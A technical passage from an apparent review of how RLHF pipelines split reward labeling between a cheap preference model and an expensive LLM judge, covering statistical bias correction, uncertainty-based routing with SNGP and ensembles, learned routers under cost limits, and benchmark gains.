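When a judge writes out its reasoning before grading, it usually assigns most of the probability to the grade it argued for, which removes much of the spread in its distribution. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a brief explanation before the grade cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling several explanations and averaging the grades would restore some of the spread, but each sample requires another call.

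*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) instead uses a decision model that returns probabilities for all the options in a single forward pass, without written reasoning. The method corrects these probabilities for bias, calibrates them against labels, and uses the resulting probability directly as the reward. This takes little compute and gives fine-grained rewards, but it omits the step-by-step checking that makes large judges accurate on math and code.

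### Correcting the reward model statistically

Replacement and averaging leave part of the reward model's error in place. If a run replaces the reward model's score $r$ with the judge's score $J$ in a random share $q$ of cases, the average score for a case is $(1-q)\,r + qJ$. At 18%, the largest share that Xu and colleagues used, a reward model's bias toward long answers would keep 82% of its strength.

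A standard correction from statistics removes the bias on average. For each case, which can be a rollout or a pair, training uses

$$\tilde r = r + \frac{Z}{q}\,(J-r),$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the judge assessed the case and 0 otherwise. $Z$ equals 1 with probability $q$, so its average is $q$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = r + \frac{q}{q}(J-r) = J.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased for the judge's reward. Any errors the judge makes remain. The price is extra noise, because $Z/q$ has variance $q(1-q)/q^2$ and the correction adds

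$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,(J-r)^2$$

to the variance. The factor $(1-q)/q$ is 1 when the judge sees half the cases, 4.6 at 18% and 14 at 6.6%, the lightest use of uncertainty-based routing in Xu and colleagues' runs.

In the example above, the preference model's difference was 0.4 and the judge's was −2. With $q = 0.18$, the corrected difference is $0.4 - 2.4/0.18 = -12.9$, and response 1's advantage falls by 4.4. In the 82% of cases where the pair isn't selected for judging, the difference stays at 0.4. The training signal is therefore correct only on average over many pairs, and capping the large corrections would bring back some of the bias.

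RLOO preserves the average because its advantages are sums of differences. GRPO preserves it only approximately, because it divides by a standard deviation that also depends on the corrected rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects policy gradients for noisy rewards in another way and has the same limitation. Its correction is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, but approximate for GRPO.

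Until recently, researchers used corrections of this kind mostly for evaluation. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) combined human and synthetic verdicts to estimate win rates, and *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) covered the case where both the cheap rater and the expensive one are automated. Frankel and colleagues brought the approach, known as prediction-powered inference, to reward model training and GRPO. They score every prompt with a cheap reward and some with a trusted reward as well. The prompts with both scores show how far off the cheap reward is.

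They also argue against removing all of the bias. However many cheap labels a team adds, the variance of an unbiased correction generally cannot fall below a floor set by the number of trusted ones. Their method therefore applies only part of the correction. In the notation used here, that means

$$\tilde r = r + a\,\frac{Z}{q}\,(J-r), \qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

Setting $a=1$ gives the full correction, and $a=q$ gives plain replacement of a random share. For an average over $n$ cases, the value with the smallest expected squared error is

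$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+\dfrac{1-q}{qn}\,D^2},$$

where $B$ is the average gap between judge and reward model and $D^2$ is the average squared gap. For a single case this gives $a=q$, so replacement is the best choice. For the 1,536 pairs in one of Xu and colleagues' batches, with $q=0.18$, it gives 0.77 even if $B^2$ is only 1% of $D^2$. A small error that all pairs share is enough to justify most of the correction.

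Frankel and colleagues tested their method by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school math with GRPO. An answer check scored 5% to 30% of the prompts, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. With 5% of prompts checked, the policy solved 72.1% of the test problems. The unbiased correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower than their method across the settings, and pooling the two rewards did worse still. When they trained reward models, pooling was competitive when 5% of the less reliable labels were wrong, but did worse than the unbiased correction when 20% were. These results are encouraging, but an answer check is close to perfect, so they do not establish how well the method works when a fallible judge supplies the trusted reward.

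### Random sampling or routing

By contrast, uncertainty-based routing adds no sampling noise but leaves every error on the unrouted pairs uncorrected. Suppose the judge and the preference model differ by 3 on a fifth of the pairs and by 0.5 on the rest, and there are enough calls to judge 18% of the pairs. A perfect router would use all its calls on the large gaps and leave an average squared error of 0.38 per pair, compared with 9.1 for uniform random sampling with the full correction.

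The comparison changes if the errors share a direction, such as all favouring longer responses. The routed signal then has an average bias of 0.46, which more data doesn't reduce, while the sampling noise averages out and falls below that bias after about 43 pairs. If the errors point in random directions, they cancel and routing remains better. Xu and colleagues' experiments can't show which case applies, because their random baseline replaced the outputs of randomly chosen pairs without dividing by $q$.

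In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) offer a compromise: they sample at random, but give each case its own probability $\pi$, proportional to the cheap model's estimated error, and divide by $\pi$ instead of $q$. The estimate stays unbiased as long as $\pi$ is above zero wherever the cheap model could be wrong. In the example, sending pairs with large gaps to the judge 54% of the time and the others 9% of the time would cut the added variance from 9.1 to 3.6. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to U-statistics, a class that includes averages over pairs.

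The gain depends on how good the error estimates are. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), poor uncertainty scores can make the results overly noisy. If the scores in the example were exactly backwards, so that pairs with small gaps were six times as likely as the others to reach the judge, the added variance would rise to 49, more than five times that of uniform sampling.

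## Which comparisons should go to the judge?

A judge call improves a label when the judge ranks the pair correctly and the preference model does not. If both give the same ranking, the call changes at most the size of the label. If only the preference model is right, the call makes the label worse. For any group of similar pairs, the average gain per call is

$$P(\text{judge right, model wrong}) - P(\text{judge wrong, model right}),$$

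which equals the judge's accuracy minus the model's. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 points more accurate than the Skywork reward model on math, 33 on code and 7 on chat, but 4 points less accurate on safety. A call on a math pair was therefore worth about five calls on chat pairs, and calls on safety pairs did slightly more harm than good.

A router has to choose comparisons before the judge gives a verdict, so it needs a signal that predicts this gain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies the same problem for questions that a small model can answer itself or pass on to a large one. Passing a question on helps only at intermediate difficulty, because both models answer the easy questions correctly and both fail on the hardest. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ranking questions by the number of steps in the reference solution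 picked out those that only the large model solved with an AUROC of 0.522. This is the chance that a random question only the large model solved ranks above a random question from the rest, so guessing would score 0.5.

The small model's mistakes were much easier to predict. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning, predicted them with an AUROC of 0.871, and routing by it beat random routing by up to nine points at the same cost. But it doesn't directly measure whether the large model would succeed. Similarly, a preference model's uncertainty can indicate that the model may be wrong, but the team has to assume that the judge will do better. RM-Bench supports that assumption for a strong judge, since R1's lead over Skywork was largest on the hard comparisons. With a small judge or research-level problems, both the preference model and the judge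 could fail.

Pishehvar and colleagues also found that semantic entropy performed well on synthetic arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted digits and operations in the question did just as well without calling any model. In RLHF, a comparable rule would send every math and code pair to the judge. Xu and colleagues compared their uncertainty score only with random selection, so their experiments don't show how much of its advantage comes from recognizing math and code.

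### Unfamiliar pairs and near ties

A preference model's uncertainty can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement among raters or from near ties, and more training data does not remove it.

Suppose the preference model gives even odds on each of two pairs. One is a pair of equally good poems, on which raters split evenly. The other is a pair of proofs from a field missing from the training data, and 95% of expert raters would choose the same one. For the poems, the model already outputs the correct difference in quality, which is zero. Asking the judge changes nothing if it declares a tie, and if it picks a winner, the training program replaces the correct zero with +2 or −2. For the proofs, the correct difference is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$, so the model's zero is far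 off and a competent judge can fix it.

A router that uses only how close the model's output is to zero would treat these pairs alike. Xu and colleagues therefore route on epistemic uncertainty. Their reasoning applies to a verdict that the program uses for a single update. If the program also retrains the reward model on the verdict, the verdict affects many later labels, which may change which pairs are worth judging.

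The case for epistemic routing is plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test it against a router that sends the judge the pairs with the closest scores. Epistemic routing can also miss errors that come from the preference model's training data. If the model learned from that data to favor long answers, it can be wrong about pairs that resemble the data, and the router is unlikely to send those pairs to the judge.

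### Why single scores make uncertainty hard to define

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between a reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt, so an arbitrary constant can be added to all of a prompt's scores. The constant doesn't affect RLOO, but it does affect measurements of uncertainty.

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. Suppose three models score one response 3, −4 and 10, and another response to the same prompt 2, −5 and 9. All three models score the first response exactly 1 higher than the second. But the standard deviation is 7 for each response, which looks like severe uncertainty, only because training happened to add a different constant to each model's scores.

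Xu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is not well defined for a model that scores single responses, and use a preference model instead. Its output is the difference itself, which has no free constant. There are other remedies. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a penalty during training,

$$\gamma\left(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\right)^2,$$

where the coefficient $\gamma$ sets its strength. This pulls the two scores for each prompt toward values that sum to zero. In the example, perfect centering would turn all three models' scores into 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would vanish. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked. A team could also measure how much the models disagree about differences between responses, because the constants cancel there too. So the ambiguity rules out a careless use of single scores, but a team that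 already has several ordinary reward models can still use them for routing.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues use a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which estimates how far a new pair lies from the training pairs and needs only one model.

The preference model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, takes the prompt and both responses as one text and produces an internal vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers at the last token. Distances between these vectors are informative only if similar texts produce similar vectors and different texts produce different ones. Spectral normalization helps by limiting how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Xu and colleagues apply it only to a linear layer in the last block, so it offers no guarantee for the whole network.

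A final layer then converts $h$ into random features:

$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_k^2}{D_r}}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ contain random numbers that stay fixed during training, $D_r = 4{,}096$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_k = 1$ sets their scale. The formula makes the inner product of two feature vectors approximately $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical pairs and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The model's raw output is a weighted sum of the features, $g=\phi(h)^\top\beta$, with weights $\beta$ learned from the preference data.

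After two epochs of training, the researchers freeze the weights and go through the training set once more to compute

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(p_i)\left(1-\sigma(p_i)\right)\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

This matrix records how well the training pairs cover each direction in the feature space. Each pair adds weight in its own direction, at most 0.25 when the model gives even odds and less when it is confident. The small constant $\tau = 0.001$ stands for having no data at all. The inverse, $\Sigma$, is the posterior covariance. It is small in directions with many training pairs and large in directions with few. The uncertainty of a new pair is

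$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi(h)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(h)},\qquad \lambda=10.$$

In a simplified case, a new pair's features have length 1 and point in a direction where the training pairs have a total weight of $w$. Then $u=\sqrt{1+10/(0.001+w)}$, which falls from about 100 with no coverage toward 1 as coverage grows. At a weight of 12, which requires at least 48 training pairs in the same direction, $u$ is about 1.35.

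The judge receives every pair whose uncertainty $u$ exceeds a threshold $\bar u$. For the others, the program divides the raw difference in quality, $g$, by $u$, so greater uncertainty shrinks the difference. At $u = 1.35$, a raw difference of 1 becomes 0.74. During policy training, the program runs the model on each pair in both orders and averages the two uncertainties. Four rollouts form six pairs, so they need 12 forward passes.

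These additions reduce accuracy only slightly. The SNGP model scored 79.3% on held-out human preferences, compared with 80.1% for the same model with an ordinary final layer, and the overall gap was also below one point on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On both benchmarks, accuracy tended to fall as the uncertainty score $u$ rose, and $u$ was higher than on data like the training set. For the same number of calls, routing by $u$ gave more accurate labels than random routing.

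### Disagreement among several models

Ensembles are the main alternative to SNGP. A team trains several reward models with different random seeds, or on different samples of the data, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The models tend to agree where training data are plentiful, but each extrapolates differently where data are missing.

Full copies multiply the cost. Xu and colleagues' preference model took 518 seconds on RM-Bench, so an ensemble of five would take about 43 minutes on the same four GPUs. Having R1 judge everything took about 85 minutes beyond the model's own time. Pishehvar and colleagues give a simple test of whether such a signal pays. If computing it takes $k$ passes of the small model, the router passes on a share $q$ of cases, and one call to the large model costs $\rho$ times as much as one small pass, then routing is cheaper than always using the large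 model only when

$$k+q\rho<\rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho>\frac{k}{1-q}.$$

Taking ten samples per question from the small model and passing 30% of questions to the large one is cheaper than sending every question to the large model only if the large model costs more than 14 times as much to run. The large model tested was about 12 times the size of the small one, so this method probably did not save money.

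Reward models pass this test easily. At \$2 per GPU-hour, evaluating one RM-Bench pair with Xu and colleagues' model cost about 0.01 cents. By the earlier estimates, a comparison costs around 60 times as much with V4 Pro and 540 times as much with Fable. If 18% of pairs go to the judge, using five reward models instead of one would raise the combined cost of reward models and judge by about a third with V4 Pro and 4% with Fable. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because the training GPUs would have to hold five models of 8 billion parameters each.

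Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of the network. *RewardUQ* compares two of this kind, one with several small output heads on a shared frozen model and one with several low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model. It also tests dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on repeated passes, and a Bayesian linear head, whose uncertainty formula closely resembles SNGP's. The adapters and dropout needed so much compute that the researchers tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

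The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of output heads when both trained on the UltraFeedback preference data. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen network did much better when that network was already a reward model instead of a general language model. A team that wants a better routing signal should therefore probably choose a better starting model before it tries a different uncertainty formula. But *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration on fixed comparisons, and did not use any of the methods to route calls or train a policy.

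### A threshold does not fix the budget

The number of calls depends on how many pairs exceed the threshold, and that number can change sharply with the data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the same values sent very different shares to the judge:

| Threshold $\bar u$ | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 2.0% | – |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 10.7% | – |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 26.7% | 6.6% |
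| 1.30 | 42.5% | 44.1% | 9.0% |
| 1.20 | – | – | 18.3% |

A team that chose 1.35 from the benchmarks would have expected 28,000 to 31,000 calls in the training run, but there were only 7,668. At the Fable price estimated earlier, these would cost about \$400 instead of \$1,500 or more. The run probably needed fewer calls because benchmark designers look for difficult and unusual pairs, whereas the training prompts were ordinary instructions, closer to the preference model's own training data.

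Here the error saved money, but a shift toward unfamiliar prompts would raise the cost. The scores also lie close together, so the budget is sensitive to small changes in the threshold. On RM-Bench, lowering the threshold from 1.45 to 1.30 raised the share of comparisons sent to the judge from 2% to 44%.

The number of judge calls was more stable within one training setup. For their random baseline, Xu and colleagues used the same thresholds only to decide how many pairs to send, then picked the pairs at random. These runs produced different policies, but their call totals stayed within 5% of those for uncertainty-based routing. A short pilot on the actual prompts and starting policy should therefore predict the number of calls much better than a benchmark, at least for a run as short as theirs.

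Sending a fixed share of each batch to the judge sets the number of calls in advance. The most uncertain 18% of 1,536 pairs is always 276 calls. But a fixed share works poorly when the number of unfamiliar pairs varies between batches. Suppose one batch of 1,000 pairs contains 50 unfamiliar ones, the next 1,000 contain 350, and the budget for both is 400 calls. A fixed share of 20% uses 150 calls on familiar pairs in the first batch and misses 150 unfamiliar pairs in the second. A well-placed threshold would select all 400 unfamiliar pairs. But if the second batch contained 600 unfamiliar pairs, the threshold would exceed the budget by 250 calls.

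A fixed share also delays the calls, because the program must score the whole batch before it can select the top 18% of pairs. With a threshold, it can send a group's uncertain pairs as soon as that group's rollouts are finished.

Recomputing the threshold during training combines some advantages of both. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting it to keep requests within the service's limit, though they did not try this. A simple version would set it to the value that would have sent 18% of pairs to the judge over the previous ten batches. An unusual batch could then receive extra calls, while a gradual rise in uncertainty would not increase the total for long. A cap on calls per batch would keep an exceptional batch from delaying training.

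### Learning a router under a cost limit

A team can train a router on examples labeled with which source was right, instead of choosing an uncertainty formula. Zhang and colleagues do this with RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which chooses between a judge's quick mode and its reasoning mode. The same mathematics applies to choosing between a preference model and a judge.

The router is a small neural network that reads numerical representations of the prompt and the two responses. For each pair $z$ it chooses an action $a$, either to reason or to answer quickly. Training maximizes the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost below a budget $C$:

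$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(z,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)]\le C.$$

Here $\pi$ is the router, $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the cost in tokens, with the quick mode counted as 1. A multiplier $\lambda$ converts the limit into a price, so the router maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]$. For a single pair, reasoning is worth it when

$$\Delta r>\lambda\,\Delta c,$$

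that is, when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the price of the extra tokens. Suppose reasoning costs 4 units more and $\lambda$ is 0.03, so the gain must exceed 12 points. A math pair on which reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 90% qualifies. A safety pair on which it raises accuracy from 90% to 92% does not. This matches the finding that reasoning helps judges mainly in math and coding.

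The user sets only the budget, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training to meet it. It raises $\lambda$ when the router goes over budget and lowers it when the router stays under. In the published training curves, $\lambda$ grew under tight budgets and fell toward zero under loose ones.

A router that meets its budget on the training data can still exceed it on other data. RACER guards against this by optimizing for the worst distribution within a set KL divergence of the training data. In practice, it gives more weight to examples where the router did badly:

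$$\text{weight for accuracy}\propto e^{(\bar r-r_i)/\tau},\qquad \text{weight for cost}\propto e^{(c_i-\bar c)/\tau}.$$

The bars denote batch averages. A smaller $\tau$ makes the router more cautious. With $\tau=1$, an example with a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as one with a correct verdict.

To test the protection, Zhang and colleagues trained routers on one dataset and applied them to another with a budget of 2. When reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a quick answer in the first dataset and 4.7 times as much in the second, the version with cost protection consistently stayed within budget but was less accurate. When reasoning was instead cheaper in the second dataset, every version met the budget, and putting extra weight on accuracy worked best.

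They also trained routers on 40,000 pairs and tested them on three benchmarks that the training data did not include. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and a budget of 4, RACER reached 85.8% accuracy at an average cost of 3.4, compared with 84.7% for an earlier router at the same cost. An additional experiment paired Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

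| Routing | Accuracy (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| RACER, budget 2 | 79.4 | 2.05 |
| Random, budget 2 | 73.0 | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget 3 | 80.9 | 2.89 |
| Random, budget 3 | 76.1 | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.12 |

With a budget of 3, RACER was more accurate than reasoning on every comparison and cost 30% less. It can be more accurate with less reasoning because reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. But with a budget of 2 it spent slightly too much, and the researchers had switched off its cost protection for the main benchmark tests. RACER usually comes close to its budget but can exceed it, so a team with a hard limit still needs a cap on calls.

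Prompting the judge to decide whether a pair needs reasoning did not work. The Qwen3 models chose reasoning for more than 99% of pairs, so this routing took as much compute as reasoning about every pair.

Unlike SNGP, a learned router can learn where the judge is right and the preference model wrong, and in which domains, such as safety, a call may not help. But each of its training examples needs a trusted label and verdicts from both the judge and the preference model, while SNGP needs only the preference data the team already has. Judging 40,000 pairs takes almost twice as many calls as the policy run in which Xu and colleagues made the most calls, though a team could reuse the router across runs or train it on fewer pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test RACER on the choice between a preference model and a judge, or during policy training.

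### Asking the judge more than once

A judge can give different scores to the same response when asked again, so a team could spend part of its budget on repeated calls. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) ask how to divide $B$ calls among $K$ responses to minimize the largest error in any response's average score. They assume that repeated scores for response $i$ vary around its true score $s_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$.

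After $n_i$ calls, the average score has a standard error of $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n_i}$. The best plan makes this equal for all responses, because otherwise moving a call to the least certain one would help. That requires calls in proportion to the variance:

$$n_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\,B,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{B}}.$$

Their error bound follows from this. For scores without extreme outliers, the chance that an average misses by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n_i\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}$. If each of the $K$ averages fails with a chance of at most $\delta/K$, then all of them are accurate with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

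$$\max_i|\hat s_i-s_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{B}\,\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of calls halves the bound. The number of responses affects the bound mainly through the sum of their variances. If every response received the same number of calls, the bound would depend on $K$ times the largest variance instead of that sum, so the method helps most when a few responses have much higher variance than the rest.

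The worst error is a natural target for an evaluation, but in RLOO each advantage averages several differences and each update averages many advantages, so the average squared error probably matters more. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, derive the best allocation for a range of error measures. For the average squared error, calls should be proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. The difference is substantial. Suppose 10,000 calls are available for 1,000 responses, of which 900 have steady scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 100 have variable ones with a standard deviation of 1:

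| Calls in proportion to | Calls per steady response | Calls per variable response | Largest standard error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal numbers) | 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.0136 |
| Variance | 2.9 | 73.5 | 0.12 | 0.0136 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 35.7 | 0.17 | 0.0078 |

Allocating calls by variance cuts the largest error by almost two thirds in this example, but it leaves the average squared error unchanged, as it would for any set of variances. Allocating by standard deviation lowers both errors here.

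Nobody knows the variances in advance, so Saha and colleagues begin with an equal number of calls per response and then give each further call to the response with the largest estimated error. They tested this by drawing from stored scores for 1,000 responses, using two small judges and four attributes. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, 50,000 adaptive calls gave a worst error of 0.265. Equal allocation gave 0.413 with the same number of calls and 0.291 with twice as many. Saha and colleagues conclude that the method can halve the number of calls. However, 50,000 adaptive calls did better than 100,000 equally allocated ones in four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, and worse in the other four.

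The method is a poor fit for live policy training, which usually allows less than one judge call per pair. Its warm-up alone took about 20 calls per response, which would come to almost 1.6 million calls for the 77,824 rollouts in Xu and colleagues' run. Repeated calls make more sense for a small fixed set that a team reuses many times, such as the pairs for testing its reward model or training a router.

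Repetition also removes only random error. If a judge always gives a wrong answer the same high score, its variance on that answer is zero, so the method gives the answer few calls. In their extension to several judges, Lee and colleagues show that each response should go to the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge that costs 0.6 cents per call and has a standard deviation of 1 has a product of 0.6, while one that costs 5.2 cents and has a standard deviation of 0.5 has a product of 1.3, so it is better to call the cheaper judge several times. But the result assumes that both judges are right on average. A reward model always returns the same score for the same text, so its variance is zero and the formula would always select it, however wrong its scores were. Choosing between a reward model and a judge therefore requires an estimate of systematic error.

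### Which errors change the update most

Some wrong labels also do more damage than others. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each response against a known answer. They assumed that the team could get known answers for only 20% of the prompts. For the rest, the program treated the policy's most common answer as correct.

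Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, is the distance between the advantages that the true label produces, $A$, and those that the guessed label produces, $\tilde A$:

$$\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2.$$

For example, a policy trained with GRPO might produce eight rollouts, of which five give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. Rewarding the majority answer gives those five rollouts an advantage of 0.77 and the others −1.29. If the true answer is 15, the two correct rollouts should have had 1.73 and the rest −0.58. The Euclidean distance between these two sets of advantages is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7, and the wrong label pushes the policy in nearly the opposite direction. If none of the eight rollouts is right, the true label gives no training signal and the distance is 2.8. If the majority is right, the distance is zero. As in Pishehvar and colleagues' experiments, help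 is most useful at medium difficulty, where the policy sometimes succeeds but usually fails.

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates how many of the remaining rollouts are right. Their system, CARE, keeps the guessed labels that seem most reliable, buys true labels for the prompts with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the remaining prompts from the update. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks:

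| Labels bought for | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% chosen by answer entropy | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% chosen by response probability | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20% with the largest true gap | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All prompts | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing prompts by the policy's uncertainty, measured by the spread of its answers or the probability of its responses, was hardly better than choosing at random. When the policy repeats the same wrong answer, its entropy is low, so these rules don't prioritize that prompt. SNGP instead measures how far a comparison is from the preference model's training data, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. But the result does show that a reasonable-looking uncertainty score can be almost useless for choosing what to label, even when the labels are perfectly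 accurate.

CARE also beat the version that was given the true gaps, probably because CARE dropped unreliable prompts while that version trained on wrong guesses. Similarly, when the calls run out in RLHF, a program could leave an uncertain pair out of the advantage instead of relying on the preference model's guess. SNGP's division by $u$ already does this to a small extent. The policy might then learn only from text on which the preference model is already confident, so a team should compare training with and without the uncertain pairs before choosing.

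### Early or late in the run

Calls may be worth saving for the end of a run, because the reward model's errors should become more common as training changes the policy, making each call more useful. A fixed threshold would automatically send more pairs to the judge as more of them exceeded it, while a fixed share per batch would use the same number of calls throughout.

Waiting to call the judge also has a drawback, because each update affects the rollouts that follow. A policy that learns a bad habit early produces more examples of it later. In Wang and colleagues' runs without true labels, accuracy improved and then collapsed. The guessed labels had been getting worse before the collapse, so correcting them only after accuracy fell would have been late. Early calls help even more if the verdicts are also used to retrain the reward model, since the improved model then scores the rest of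 the run.

No published experiment appears to have compared making calls early in a run with making them late, for the same total number of calls. Xu and colleagues report calls per run, not per batch. Wang and colleagues' budget is an average over the run, which would allow uneven spending, but their method selects a fixed share of every batch. The nearest parallel is *SeqRoute* (2026), which sends each user message in a four-turn conversation to either a small or a large model. Its router takes the remaining budget as input along with the message, so it can learn to save money for later turns. In RLHF, however, each update changes the policy, while the models in a conversation stay the same.

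A simple, direct test would compare three runs with about 10,500 calls each, as in Xu and colleagues' middle setting. One run would use all its calls in the first 38 of its 76 batches, another would use them in the last 38, and the third would spread them evenly. Until someone tries this, a reasonable default is to spread the calls evenly and also send the judge a small random sample of the pairs that the router would not have sent. Twenty such calls per batch would total 1,520 over the run and cost about \$80 with Fable. Every ten batches, they would provide an estimate of how often the judge disagrees with the preference model on these pairs, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If that rate rises during training, the remaining calls should go to later batches and the threshold should be lowered.

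## How much do judge calls improve the labels and the trained policy?

Xu and colleagues tested their router by measuring how often the combined labels were right on two benchmarks with known answers, and then by training policies with the same system. Sending less than half of the benchmark pairs to the judge raised label accuracy by 4 to 14 points. Using the judge in training raised the policies' win rates by only one or two points, which is within the error of the evaluation.

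### Accuracy on benchmarks

The preference model was trained on 6,766 human comparisons. The raters also rated each preference's strength from 1 to 3, and the training loss gave stronger preferences more weight. In the table, random routing sends DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs as uncertainty-based routing. The last column shows how many more labels uncertainty-based routing got right per 100 calls added since the row above.

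| Benchmark | Pairs judged | Calls | Uncertainty routing (%) | Random routing (%) | Extra correct labels per 100 added calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 | – |
| | 1.9% | 58 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 36 |
| | 9.2% | 274 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 17 |
| | 24.1% | 719 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 9 |
| | 42.5% | 1,270 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 5 |
| | 100% | 2,985 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | – |
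| | 2.0% | 242 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 35 |
| | 10.7% | 1,285 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 33 |
| | 26.7% | 3,188 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 31 |
| | 44.1% | 5,270 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 30 |
| | 100% | 11,943 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 11 |

The average gain per call is the judge's accuracy minus the preference model's, so a short identity explains these numbers. If a share $q$ of the pairs goes to the judge, whose accuracy on them is $j$ while the preference model's is $m$, then

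$$\text{gain}=q\,(j-m).$$

With random routing, the judge's expected lead, $j-m$, is 5.0 points on RewardBench and 20.1 on RM-Bench at every budget. Multiplying this lead by $q$ predicts all eight random-routing scores to within about 0.3 points. The remaining error arises partly because both benchmarks average four domains equally instead of averaging over all pairs, which also makes the last column of the table approximate.

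With uncertainty-based routing, the judge's lead over the preference model depends on which pairs the judge receives. On RewardBench, the lead falls quickly from about 36 points on the 58 most uncertain pairs to about 1 point on the least uncertain 57%. The preference model is right on most of those least uncertain pairs, so the judge has few errors to correct. On RM-Bench, the lead stays above 30 points until the judge has received 44% of the pairs, because the preference model makes many more mistakes there.

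The best budget therefore depends on the data. If each comparison costs 5.2 cents, as estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, and the judge is as accurate as R1, the first extra correct labels on RewardBench cost about 14 cents each and the last ones cost more than \$4 each. On RM-Bench, extra correct labels cost 15 to 17 cents each until 44% of comparisons are sent to the judge, and 47 cents each after that.

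Sending every pair to the judge can lower accuracy. On RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons, the preference model scored 95.8% alone and the judge scored 95.5%. Sending the judge only the pairs the preference model was uncertain about, 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs, gave 98.3% on chat. The judge was more accurate than the preference model on the uncertain pairs and less accurate on the others.

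On RM-Bench, most of the gain came from math and code. At the 44% budget, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on math and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat and from 91.2% to 92.7% on safety. The simpler rule of sending math and code pairs to the judge might have done as well, since those subjects make up 757 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts. If the same 5,270 calls had been used on randomly chosen math and code pairs, the identity predicts an overall score of 81.5%, compared with 81.9% for uncertainty-based routing. At the smaller budgets, the predicted scores are also within half a point of the actual scores for uncertainty-based routing. Uncertainty-based routing did send useful chat and safety pairs to the judge, which the simpler rule would miss. But on this benchmark, its advantage over random routing is about the same as a team could get by routing prompts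 by subject.

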